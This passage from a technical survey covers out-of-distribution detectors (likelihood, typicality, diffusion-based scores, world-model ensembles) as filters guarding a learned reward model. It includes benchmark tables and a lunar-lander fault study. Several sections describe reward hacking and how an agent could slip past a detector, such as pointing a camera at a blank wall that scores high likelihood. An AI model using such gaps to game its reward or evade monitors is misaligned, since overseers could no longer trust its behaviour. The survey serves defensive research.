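where ‖z‖² is the sum of the squared numbers. The density is highest at the mode, where every number is zero. In a real sample each squared number averages 1, so the sum is close to 3,072 and the log density is about 1,536 nats below the mode. (A nat is the unit of the natural logarithm, about 1.44 bits.) This shortfall hardly varies, with a standard deviation of only 39 nats.

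Samples therefore almost never come near the point of highest density. They lie in a thin shell about 55.4 units from the centre, and the chance that one falls within half that distance is less than 1 in 10⁴²⁴. The density in this inner ball is at least 10⁵⁰⁰ times higher than in the shell, but the ball has only about 1/10⁹²⁵ of the volume the shell encloses. The thousand heads in VIPER's coin example are also a mode that samples almost never come near.

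A 95% level set is a solid ball that includes the centre, so a filter based on it accepts a list of 3,072 zeros as the most ordinary observation possible. A typicality test rejects that list because it flags unusually high log densities as well as unusually low ones. But the test also accepts a list with one entry of 55.4 and 3,071 zeros, which has the same log density as a typical sample even though no real sample looks like that.

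### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh raise a more basic objection, which applies even to a perfect density model. Density is probability per unit of volume, so it depends on how the observation is recorded. If a reversible function f converts x to new coordinates, the density becomes

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|,

where the determinant of J, the matrix of f's derivatives, measures how much f stretches space around x.

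In the one-dimensional example, suppose a developer replaces x with u, the share of training data that lies below x. Then x = 0 becomes 0.5, and x = 6 becomes 0.999999999. The conversion loses no information, but u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every observation now has a density of 1. A level-set filter cannot distinguish 0 from 6, and a typicality test accepts both. The same construction works in any number of dimensions. Le Lan and Dinh also prove that other conversions can put the densities in any order. Some can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while the overall distribution stays the same.

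They conclude that a sound detector, given unlimited data, should classify an observation the same way in every reversible format. The accurate set meets this requirement, unlike level sets and typical sets, because a reward model's error on an observation doesn't depend on the observation's format.

Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that developers rarely choose a format to fool a detector. But developers do choose between raw pixels and latent codes, and camera makers choose how sensors turn light into numbers, usually without considering detection. Text is discrete, so it has no volume to stretch, but how a system splits it into tokens can affect probabilities in a similar way. A density filter therefore relies on an assumption about its input format that someone should be able to justify.

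### Poor training or a poor score?

Researchers disagree about whether better density models would remove the paradox. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, argue that even a perfect model can show it. If a model P scores data from another distribution Q, the average log-likelihood is

−KL(Q‖P) − H(Q).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between Q and P, and H is the entropy of Q. A concentrated Q has low entropy, so its gain from the second term can exceed its loss from the first.

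The 3,072-dimensional bell curve shows how large the effect can be. Let P be a perfect model of it, and let Q have the same centre but half the standard deviation. Q's divergence from P lowers its samples' average score under P by 977 nats, but Q's lower entropy raises it by 2,129 nats. Samples from Q therefore score 1,152 nats higher on average than samples from the bell curve itself.

In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) added random noise to the SVHN images only, then scored them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA. Noise with a standard deviation of about 1% of the pixel range was enough to bring the AUROC close to 1. This supports the entropy explanation, although noise also makes house numbers less like photographs at a fine scale.

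Zhang and colleagues, who proved that every single-input test has a blind spot, blame poor model fit instead. They assume that the two datasets do not overlap, so a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give house numbers zero density and the divergence would be infinite. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that real models do not behave this way, so model fit may be part of the problem.

Just and Ghosal provide the best evidence for this side. They fitted a single multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10, including the correlations between all pairs of pixel values. Its average log-likelihood was 5,060 on CIFAR-10 test images and about −199,000 on SVHN, and it separated the two datasets perfectly. A more recent type of flow also separated them perfectly, so likelihood can evidently distinguish this pair if the model is suitable.

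However, a better density model is not necessarily better at detecting distribution shift. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, the bell curve scored an AUROC of 0.865 and a small flow 0.918. A larger flow scored 0.735 and the largest model 0.5, although both fitted the clothing images better. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that detection steadily improved as they deliberately degraded a density model of image features.

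They explain this with two bell curves, one centred on 0 for the familiar data and one centred on 2 for the unfamiliar data. An exact model of the familiar data assigns −2 and 2 the same density, although only 2 is likely to be unfamiliar, and its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left scores 0.92, because it assigns lower densities to larger numbers, and larger numbers are more likely to be unfamiliar. The detector needs the ratio of x's density under the unfamiliar distribution to its density under the familiar one, and p(x) is only the denominator.

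The disagreement depends largely on whether real datasets overlap. Le Lan and Dinh argue that a little random noise makes every image possible in every dataset. That may be true, but a perfect model could still give images of house numbers a very low density, so poor fit probably contributes to the CIFAR-10 result. The bell-curve examples show that even a perfect fit would not make likelihood a reliable detector in general. A developer whose filter fails this way can't count on longer training or a larger model to fix it.

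### Repairs and what they assume

A likelihood-ratio detector subtracts the log-likelihood under a background model from the log-likelihood under the main one. The stretching factors cancel, so the score doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. The entropy terms also cancel on average. The drawback is that the background model is a guess about what unfamiliar data look like. Some researchers train it on perturbed versions of the familiar images, and others on millions of unrelated pictures. In Kim and Yoon's tests, a likelihood ratio reached an AUROC of 0.851 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but only 0.087 on MNIST against FashionMNIST.

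A complexity correction uses an image compressor such as PNG as the background model. Simple images compress well and get inflated likelihoods, so the method lowers their scores to compensate. This assumes that the images that compress well are the same ones the generative model is biased toward. The method also needs a suitable compressor, which many kinds of data lack.

Typicality tests need no background model. They assume that unfamiliar data will have unusual likelihoods, and fail when the two sets of likelihoods overlap.

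*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) summarises a geometric fix that Kamkari and colleagues proposed in 2024. The method flags points with a high likelihood and a low estimated local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which the model's data can vary around a point. A region with few such directions can have a very high density and still contain almost no probability, like the centre of the 3,072-dimensional bell curve. The method relies on the model having learned this local geometry correctly, and it requires too much computation for large modern flows.

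Bomatter and colleagues' own fix, SITN, tests images without using the likelihood. It runs a trained flow backwards to turn an image into 3,072 numbers. If the image comes from the training distribution and the flow is accurate, these should look like independent draws from a standard bell curve. One test checks whether the values follow that curve, and another looks for patterns among neighbouring values. SITN compares both results with those for held-out familiar images and uses whichever is more unusual. It would catch the list with one entry of 55.4, which passes a typicality test.

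The table gives the AUROC of each method on the same flows.

| Trained on | Tested against | Likelihood | Typicality | Complexity correction | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.986 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.986 |

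SITN is the best method in every row, but 0.671 for telling faces from animals and vehicles is still poor. SITN also tends to flag familiar images with large plain backgrounds, because the flow fails to turn a uniform patch into proper noise. The older repairs are fragile. For example, the complexity correction scored 0.077 on CelebA against SVHN here, but 0.800 in Kim and Yoon's tests, which used a different flow. Success on one pair of datasets, or with one model, is weak evidence that a detector will work with another pair or model.

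### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs might be a poor safety monitor. Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a monitor by the model errors it catches, since that is its purpose. When they brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% after moderate brightening and 37.9% at the strongest setting. A detector that flagged every moderately brightened image would discard about four correct answers for each error it prevented. It would also miss all the errors on the originals, because those images are familiar.

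The group then tested six monitors on 27 unfamiliar datasets with two network designs. Good scores for detecting unfamiliar data could give a false impression of safety, and the monitor that scored best on detection was not reliably the best at catching errors.

Li and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint. They object that popular detectors don't measure whether an input came from another distribution, but something else, such as a classifier's uncertainty about its label. A classifier can be uncertain about a familiar photograph, for example, because it shows two objects. Their Bayesian classifier, which tracked uncertainty about its own weights, even got worse at detection as its training set grew, because more data reduced that uncertainty. This is a reason to be cautious about using disagreement within an ensemble of reward models to test whether an input is familiar. They also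 recommend deciding first whether a system should detect a shift or cope with it. For an image from a different hospital's scanner, a correct answer is usually more useful than a warning that the image is unfamiliar.

Familiarity is a defensible stand-in for accuracy. When an image shows something outside a classifier's list of labels, every answer is wrong, so an unfamiliar image of this kind is always misclassified. More importantly, a familiarity score can be computed without knowing the correct answer. Guérin and colleagues call errors easy to measure because their test images come with correct answers, but an agent that has just reached a new situation has none.

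This supports using a familiarity score while the agent runs, but not evaluating detectors on familiarity alone, because developers can still collect labels for a sample of new situations and check whether the detector flags the ones the reward model gets wrong.

### A likelihood filter in front of a reward model

The accurate set matters most for a reward model. Overrated observations matter more than underrated ones because optimisation steers the agent towards them, while underrated ones only lead it to miss an opportunity. A useful test of a filter would therefore be to collect observations from an optimised policy, have people label them, and measure how many of the overrated ones the filter catches. Guérin and colleagues also found that monitors improve when developers remove misclassified examples from the monitor's training data. The equivalent here would be to fit the generative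 model only to labelled observations that the reward model scores correctly.

A robot could exploit the high likelihood of simple images. Suppose it can turn its camera to a blank wall, and the reward model overrates blank images. In the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, a uniform image scored 0.589 bits per dimension and an ordinary one 3.464, so the uniform image's log-likelihood was about 6,100 nats higher. A filter that rejects only low likelihoods would accept the wall. A soft penalty that adds λ log p(x) to the reward would make the problem worse, because the robot would receive about 6,100λ more for each blank frame than for an ordinary one. VIPER's motionless robot arms suggest that agents do find such rewards.

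A typicality test would flag the wall, but it can also flag in-distribution images. In Bomatter and colleagues' experiments, it rated some of CIFAR-10's own pictures with plain backgrounds as the most unfamiliar. A robot that sometimes has good reason to face a wall would set off false alarms.

A policy produces many observations, so a developer can also test them in batches. The batch version of the typical-set test compares the average log density of the batch with its expected value. It detects the policy from the one-dimensional example that produces x = 2 every time, because the average log density of a thousand such observations is 1.5 nats too low, while chance variation would account for only about 0.02. But a policy that always produces x = 1 passes, because the log density at 1 exactly equals the average for the bell curve.

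A batch test can compare more than one statistic. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a generative model made of many small distributions, each covering some of the variables. They average the likelihoods from many of these distributions over a batch and compare each average with the value the model predicts. On tabular data and MNIST digits, this detected shifts better than the overall likelihood or typicality did. It can also show which variables have changed, though it misses any shift that leaves all the averages the same. For a reward model, such a test could show that the policy has moved away from the labelled data, but it would not identify which individual rewards to distrust.

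## Detecting unfamiliar images with diffusion models

Because of the likelihood paradox, many recent detectors ignore the density and instead use how a diffusion model behaves when it removes noise. The simplest score, reconstruction error, can fail in much the same way as likelihood: it can rate images of house numbers as more familiar than the photographs the model was trained on. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) explains this failure and adds a second signal to compensate for it. Its main tests sort static images by dataset and involve no reward model or agent.

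### Reconstruction error as a score

To score an image x, the detector first mixes it with random noise ε:

x_t = αx + βε,

where α sets how much of the image remains and β sets the strength of the noise. The score is the squared difference between x and the denoising network's estimate of it, averaged over several noise levels.

Training minimises the same squared error on familiar images, so the ideal denoiser outputs an average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability under the training data. Only intermediate noise levels are useful, because the denoiser can recover almost any image when there is very little noise, and it outputs the average training image whatever it receives when the noise is very heavy.

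### Why unfamiliar images can be easier to restore

Javid and colleagues proved that, for an ideal denoiser at a given noise level,

mean error on unfamiliar images − mean error on familiar images = B + M.

B, the denoisability gap, compares how hard the two sets are to restore when each has its own ideal denoiser. It is negative if the unfamiliar images are easier. M, the mismatch, is the average squared difference between the two denoisers' outputs on noisy unfamiliar images, so it cannot be negative. On average, reconstruction error ranks the two sets the wrong way round whenever B is negative and larger in magnitude than M.

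In a simple case, the familiar data follow the standard normal distribution from the earlier one-dimensional example. The unfamiliar data follow a normal distribution with the same mean but half the standard deviation, and the added noise has a standard deviation of 1.

- The ideal denoiser for familiar data halves the noisy number, and its mean squared error on familiar data is 0.5.
- The ideal denoiser for unfamiliar data divides the noisy number by five, and its error on unfamiliar data is 0.2. B is therefore 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3.
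- On unfamiliar data, the two outputs differ by 0.3 times the noisy number, whose mean square is 1.25. M is therefore 0.09 × 1.25 = 0.1125.

The sum is −0.1875, so the familiar denoiser has an error of 0.3125 on unfamiliar data, compared with 0.5 on the data it was designed for. The detector's AUROC is about 0.30, which is worse than random guessing. For a single number x, the expected error is x²/4 + 1/4, which grows with distance from zero. In this example, reconstruction error ranks observations exactly as likelihood does, so it misses the same unfamiliar observations.

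The same thing happens with real images. Javid and colleagues estimated both terms for models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with SVHN's house numbers as the unfamiliar set. House numbers were easier to restore, and the mismatch cancelled only 18% to 51% of that advantage.

This corrects an argument in *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) that denoising error should be larger on average for unfamiliar inputs. The paper's inequality compares two denoisers on the same unfamiliar data, where the one trained on familiar data does have the larger error (0.3125 against 0.2 in the example). A detector instead compares one denoiser's errors on familiar and unfamiliar data, which the inequality doesn't cover.

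### Sensitivity as a second signal

DUO also measures how strongly the network responds to small changes in its input. To see why this helps, suppose every familiar observation is either −1 or 1, with equal probability, and every unfamiliar one is 0. The noise again has a standard deviation of 1. Given a noisy number y, the denoiser outputs the average of −1 and 1, weighted by their probabilities given y, which is tanh(y).

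| True observation | Mean squared error | Average slope of the denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 (familiar) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0 (unfamiliar) | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The denoiser restores 0 better than the familiar values because it tends to output values in the middle. But its output also changes fastest there, since a small change in the input shifts the balance between the two familiar values. The slope therefore identifies the unfamiliar observation even though the error does not. With half the noise, the error is larger for the unfamiliar observation, at 0.64 compared with 0.07 for familiar data.

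Javid and colleagues proved a general version of this result, in which the familiar data lie on two parallel sheets and the unfamiliar data lie midway between them. The result doesn't apply to every distribution. In the bell-curve example, the denoiser's slope is 1/2 everywhere, so sensitivity can't distinguish familiar data from unfamiliar data.

EigenScore measures sensitivity at the denoiser's output, but later layers can weaken the response, so DUO measures it at an intermediate layer. DUO nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions, a small step each way, and records how the layer's activations change. Its score is the total strength of the three strongest response patterns. In the tests with house numbers, unfamiliar images raised sensitivity at intermediate layers, but the difference at the output was close to zero or reversed.

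### Choosing the settings without unfamiliar data

A developer has to choose the layer, the noise levels and the weight of each signal before knowing what unfamiliar observations will look like. DUO chooses them using 500 held-out familiar images.

1. It rotates the images or turns them upside down, and selects the layer whose sensitivity best separates the altered copies from the originals.
2. It measures sensitivity on the unaltered images at several noise levels, and keeps the three levels at which it varies least relative to its mean. Steadier levels get more weight.
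3. It rescales both signals to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on familiar images, and combines them as γ × reconstruction + (1 − γ) × sensitivity. A formula sets γ from the correlation between the signals on familiar images and from how far each one moves on the altered copies.

The weight on reconstruction was 0.21 for CIFAR-10 and 0.51 for CelebA's faces. The procedure assumes that a layer that responds to upside-down pictures will also respond to whatever unfamiliar images the system receives later.

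Javid and colleagues tested how much performance this sacrifices by using one unfamiliar dataset to help choose the layer and noise levels in a variant of the method. The average AUROC rose from 0.897 to 0.920, but essentially all of the net gain came from cases where that dataset was also the test dataset. Examples of the exact shift a system will face are valuable, but a developer guarding a reward model would rarely have them in advance.

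### Results on image datasets

The main benchmark uses four datasets, each in turn as the familiar set against the other three. The table gives AUROCs.

| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Reconstruction only | Sensitivity only | DUO | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.965 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 0.944 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.558 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.888 |
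| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.601 | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.880 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.148 | 0.988 | 0.986 | 0.810 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.827 | 0.800 | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.524 | 0.633 | 0.657 | 0.642 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.697 | 0.501 | 0.544 | 0.427 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.122 | 0.899 | 0.839 | 0.661 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 0.861 | 0.995 | 0.992 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.994 | 0.866 | 0.994 | 0.982 |
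| SVHN | CelebA | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| Average | | 0.704 | 0.856 | 0.897 | 0.838 |

DUO's average is about 6 points above that of EigenScore, the best earlier detector in the comparison. The EigenScore preprint reported a higher average of 0.869, which would halve the gap. But Shoushtari and colleagues had tuned EigenScore's settings for each pair on validation images that included the unfamiliar set. They claimed a gain of up to 5 points over earlier detectors in the preprint and up to 2 in the 2026 conference version.

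DUO is also about 34 times faster than EigenScore, taking 0.28 seconds per image on one A100 graphics processor, compared with 9.48 for EigenScore. That is still slow for reinforcement learning. Scoring an Atari agent's 50 million steps one at a time would take more than five months.

DUO is weakest when CIFAR-100 is the familiar set, and it barely beats guessing when the unfamiliar images are faces. Reconstruction error alone does better on the faces, so the rotated images led to a poor choice of weight. DiffPath, a 2024 detector that follows an image's path as a diffusion model turns it into noise, scored 0.887 on this pair, although its model had been trained on those same faces. CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is a more typical hard case, and DUO's AUROC there is 0.876. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, DUO would catch about half of the unfamiliar images at a 5% false-alarm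 rate.

The near-OOD tests pair the two CIFAR sets with each other and with TinyImageNet, another collection of everyday objects. DUO averaged 0.835 and EigenScore 0.794, but DiffPath was better on both TinyImageNet pairs. On larger images, with human faces as the familiar set, DUO scored 0.999 at detecting both animal faces and microscope pictures, while the best earlier detector averaged 0.826. With the much more varied ImageNet as the familiar set, DUO scored 0.952 on house numbers but 0.813 on textures.

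### Related detectors

*SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) needs far fewer calls to the network. It divides the squared slope of the log density by its curvature, both of which a diffusion model can estimate. For the earlier bell curve in 3,072 dimensions, this ratio is ‖z‖²/3,072. SCOPED therefore flags a list of zeros, which scores 0, but accepts the list with a single entry of 55.4, because that list scores about 1, as a typical sample does. The typicality test also accepts that list. In Javid and colleagues' comparison, SCOPED averaged 0.756.

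*GEPC* checks whether the network's predictions change consistently when an image is flipped, rotated or shifted. It took 0.15 seconds per image and averaged 0.784. It also maps where the changes are inconsistent, which could help a person see what triggered an alarm.

A continuous normalising flow learns a velocity field that gradually turns random noise into realistic data. In *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the likelihood paradox in a flow that generates speech. They instead examined the velocity field around a single speech sound, using the rest of the recording as context, and detected mispronunciations better than likelihood did. Scoring each part separately helps because an average over a whole observation can hide a small anomaly, and it could similarly hide an exploit that affects only a few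 pixels of a game frame.

### Guarding a learned reward

No published experiment appears to use a diffusion-based OOD score to filter a reward model's inputs. The closest is DOSER, the method in *Beyond Penalization*, which guards a Q-function, a network that predicts the total future reward of an action. A Q-function can overrate unfamiliar inputs, as a reward model can, but DOSER's Q-function learns from recorded rewards, not human judgements.

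DOSER trains one diffusion model on the logged actions and another on the logged states. On nine simulated locomotion datasets, penalising every flagged action gave an average score of 91.6. Treating promising and harmful actions differently raised this to 93.2, about level with the best competing method's 93.0. The best threshold was stricter for narrow datasets than for varied ones.

In *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, Raonic, Mishra and Lanthaler (2026) use a diffusion model to estimate the joint likelihood of an input and another network's prediction for it. They designed this method for scientific tasks such as weather forecasting. A reward model also predicts a number, so the same method could flag an implausible reward even when the observation is ordinary. It would need reference examples with trustworthy rewards, which comparisons between clips do not directly provide.

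Work on image generators usually constrains the generator instead of filtering its outputs. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) recommends keeping the tuned generator close to the original when the reward is learned. This constraint may only delay reward over-optimisation. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that penalising divergence from the original model slowed reward hacking, but that runs with and without the penalty showed similar hacking at similar rewards.

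### Gradual drift and optimised inputs

Most of these tests measure how well a detector separates two fixed collections of images, but an agent's observations change gradually as it learns and may resemble the familiar data throughout. Javid and colleagues ran a small test closer to this situation, using recorded movements of three simulated robots and diffusion models that plan such movements. When the familiar data was the history of a policy's training, DUO detected random behaviour almost perfectly. It scored only 0.51 to 0.58 on behaviour from a moderately skilled policy, which resembles part of that history. Missing this shift may be harmless if the reward model is accurate on all of the history, but it means the detector cannot show that the policy's behaviour has narrowed.

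Barkley and colleagues distinguished between two tasks, standing and walking, in which a simulated humanoid obeys the same physics but earns different rewards. Their detector took the reward as input, along with the observations and action, which may have made the tasks easier to tell apart.

Optimisation can find the inputs that a detector misses, as in the one-dimensional example. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2024) adjusted a generator's random starting noise to raise a reward. In a simple example, every output was out-of-distribution after 1,000 steps. The paper attributes such failures to unusual starting noise, such as a list of zeros, on which the network is inaccurate.

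A reward-seeking agent could also exploit the fact that reconstruction error works poorly on simple images. If the robot turned its camera to a blank wall, the image would probably have a low error as well as a high likelihood. DUO's sensitivity signal might flag the image, but Javid and colleagues did not test it on blank images or against an agent trained to avoid detection.

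## Eight detectors compared on faults in a lunar-landing task

Unlike an image classifier's inputs, an agent's observations depend partly on its own earlier actions. A small fault can therefore grow by leading the agent to act differently and reach situations it never met in training. Other faults change how one observation leads to the next, although each observation looks normal on its own. If a spacecraft's engine becomes twice as strong, the craft's height and speed at any moment may be ordinary, but its speed changes too much for the action the agent took.

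*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares eight detectors on faults of both kinds. The detectors protect a trained policy by warning that conditions have changed since training. The benchmark does not include a learned reward model.

### One spacecraft, nine faults

In the simulator LunarLander, an agent lands a small spacecraft. Each observation consists of eight numbers, which give the craft's position, velocity, tilt and rotation, and show whether each leg touches the ground. At every step the agent fires the left, right or main engine, or does nothing. The researchers trained one policy until it landed well, then froze it. They recorded 30 clean flights to fit the detectors and 20 test flights for each of nine faults. Each flight lasted 500 steps. In the test flights, the fault began at step 166 and continued until the end.

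| Fault | What happens from step 166 |
|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Random errors appear in every reading |
| Sensor dropout | Readings randomly become zero |
| Correlation break | Some readings appear in shuffled order, though each keeps its usual range |
| Regime switch | All readings shift and spread out |
| Observation delay | Each observation is up to ten steps old |
| Stuck actuator | The craft often repeats an old engine action instead of the commanded one |
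| Dynamics scaling | Every movement becomes larger by a constant factor |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | Movements become larger only when the main engine fires |
| Gradual drift | Movements grow larger over 200 steps |

The researchers created the first five faults by editing recordings of normal flights. They applied the other four while the craft was flying, so the policy's reactions to the fault affected the rest of the flight.

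### What each detector measures

Three of the detectors judge one observation x at a time.

- Mahalanobis distance measures how far x is from the average clean observation μ, allowing for how the readings normally vary together. The score is (x − μ)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(x − μ), where Σ is the covariance matrix and λI is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable. Apart from that correction, it ranks observations exactly as the likelihood under a fitted multivariate bell curve would.
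- Kernel density estimation places a small bump K on each of the n clean observations and averages the bumps. The density is p(x) = (1/nhᵈ) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h), where h is the width of a bump and d is the number of readings. The score is −log p(x).
- For an autoencoder with encoder f and decoder g, the score is the reconstruction error, ‖x − g(f(x))‖².

Two other detectors predict the next state from the current state and action, using several neural networks trained on different random samples of the clean data.

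- Ensemble disagreement measures how much the M networks' predictions differ. The score is (1/M) Σ ‖ŝₘ − s̄‖², where ŝₘ is one network's prediction and s̄ is the average.
- In the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), each network outputs a bell curve over possible next states. The detector draws several samples from each curve and compares them with the state that actually follows. The score is the smallest error, min ‖s − ŝₘₖ‖², over all networks m and samples k.

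Both of these methods use world models, but one measures how much the networks' predictions disagree, while PEDM measures how far the predictions are from what happens. Suppose the craft is at height 10, every network predicts that it will fall to 9, and it falls to 8. The disagreement is zero, but PEDM's error is close to 1. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEDM with five networks and 200 samples from each. Under the benchmark's scoring rule, a next state counts as unusual only if it is far from every sample.

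The last three detectors follow the flight over time.

- The time-series detector summarises the last few observations with statistics such as means, variances and slopes, and measures how unusual the summary is.
- CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up deviations so that a small but lasting change becomes visible. Its score is g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − ν − k), where e_t is the monitored quantity, ν is its normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation.
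- Lyapunov divergence finds a similar moment in the clean data and measures how quickly the two flights separate.

### Comparing scores at the same moment

A detector's score can rise during a normal flight, for example when the craft nears the ground and its motion becomes harder to predict. A test that compared scores before and after step 166 would count this rise as detecting a fault. To measure the effect, Mittag and colleagues labelled the later part of fault-free flights as faulty. The Lyapunov detector got an AUROC of 0.812, and five others, including PEDM, got AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68.

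The benchmark avoids this problem with matched-time evaluation, which compares the score at each step of a faulty flight with the score at the same step of a clean flight with the same random seed. Under this rule, the Lyapunov detector's average AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539, and PEDM's fell from 0.935 to 0.874.

### Which detector found which fault

The table shows averages over the nine faults. "Clean steps flagged" is the false-positive rate when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps, so a detector no better than chance would flag about 95% of clean steps too. "Delay" is the number of steps from the start of the fault to the first alarm, using the detector's own threshold rather than the 95% one. A delay of 334 means the detector raised no alarm.

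| Detector | AUROC | Clean steps flagged | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

The averages hide large differences between faults. The next table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each one.

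| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Clean steps flagged | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Sensor dropout | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Correlation break | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Regime switch | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Stuck actuator | Kernel density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Dynamics scaling | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
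| Gradual drift | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Observation delay | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

Kernel density did best on the regime switch because this fault moves the readings away from the clean data, and a density score measures that directly. It detected the stuck actuator indirectly, because repeating the wrong engine action soon pushes the craft into unusual positions and speeds, which have low density. It therefore cannot tell a stuck engine from any other cause of unusual flight. PEDM had a disadvantage on the stuck actuator because the recordings it uses contain the commanded action instead of the one the engine carried out.

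Delayed observations are hard to detect because each one is a real observation from a few steps earlier, and they arrive in the right order. Only the match between observations and actions is wrong, and the craft may not move far enough in ten steps to make this obvious.

The low score for action-conditioned dynamics may come partly from the labels. The benchmark counts every step after the onset as faulty, even when the main engine is off and the craft moves normally. If the main engine fires on 30% of the steps after the onset, a detector that scored all of those steps above every clean one, but did no better than chance on the rest, would have an AUROC of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. PEDM's 0.636 is close to this.

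### Good rankings and late alarms

PEDM has the highest average AUROC but also the longest average delay. Delay depends on the alarm threshold, which AUROC does not use. The researchers set PEDM's threshold at its highest score on the held-out clean data. Most faulty steps scored below this threshold, even when they scored well above the matching clean steps. With dynamics scaling, PEDM took 297 steps to raise an alarm, while the time-series detector took 27 despite a slightly lower AUROC of 0.899.

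A lower threshold shortens the delay. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) set it at the 95th percentile of clean scores in a follow-up study, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. PEDM then raised an alarm after 12.5 steps on average, though on a different set of faults and tasks. A detector that flagged steps at random with the same 5% false-alarm rate would raise its first alarm after about 20 steps, so a short delay is weak evidence that a detector has detected a fault. In the lunar-landing test, CUSUM was the fastest detector on the action-conditioned dynamics fault, but its AUROC on that fault was 0.470, slightly worse than guessing.

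### The cost of false alarms

Even the 17% false-positive rate for dynamics scaling amounts to about 57 false alarms over 334 steps of a clean flight. If one flight in a hundred had this fault, PEDM would correctly flag about 317 of the last 334 steps in the faulty flight. It would also wrongly flag about 5,600 steps over the same period in the other 99 flights, so roughly 19 out of 20 alarms would be false.

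The result is also for a severe version of the fault, in which every movement becomes 2.2 times as large. When movements were only 15% larger than normal, PEDM's AUROC was 0.608, and catching 95% of the faulty steps meant flagging 70% of the clean ones.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the system does next. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) describes a controller for a simulated particle accelerator that switches to a slower method in unfamiliar conditions. A variational autoencoder compresses measurements of the particle beam into three numbers, and their Mahalanobis distance from the training distribution determines which method controls the magnets. When the researchers gradually moved one magnet by a metre, the distance rose from roughly 2–4 to 5–6. A false alarm here slows tuning but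 does not stop the machine. If a filter instead withheld reward after each alarm, false alarms would discourage an agent from ordinary behaviour.

### Earlier detectors and tests

Early methods used the agent's own uncertainty. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues tested this idea in *Uncertainty-based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), using a grid world and a continuous environment, and they could modify both by increasing amounts. Their detector assumes that an agent's value estimates are less certain in situations it rarely saw in training. A related detector uses policy entropy, which is high when a policy spreads its probability evenly over many actions. Both detectors can fail because a neural network can be confident in a situation it has never seen.

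*Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) compared three ways to estimate this uncertainty. In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart, an ensemble of networks had an AUROC of 0.993 when the pole was four times its normal length. In a pendulum task, no method scored above 0.727. These are each method's best scores over many modified environments, so typical performance was presumably worse.

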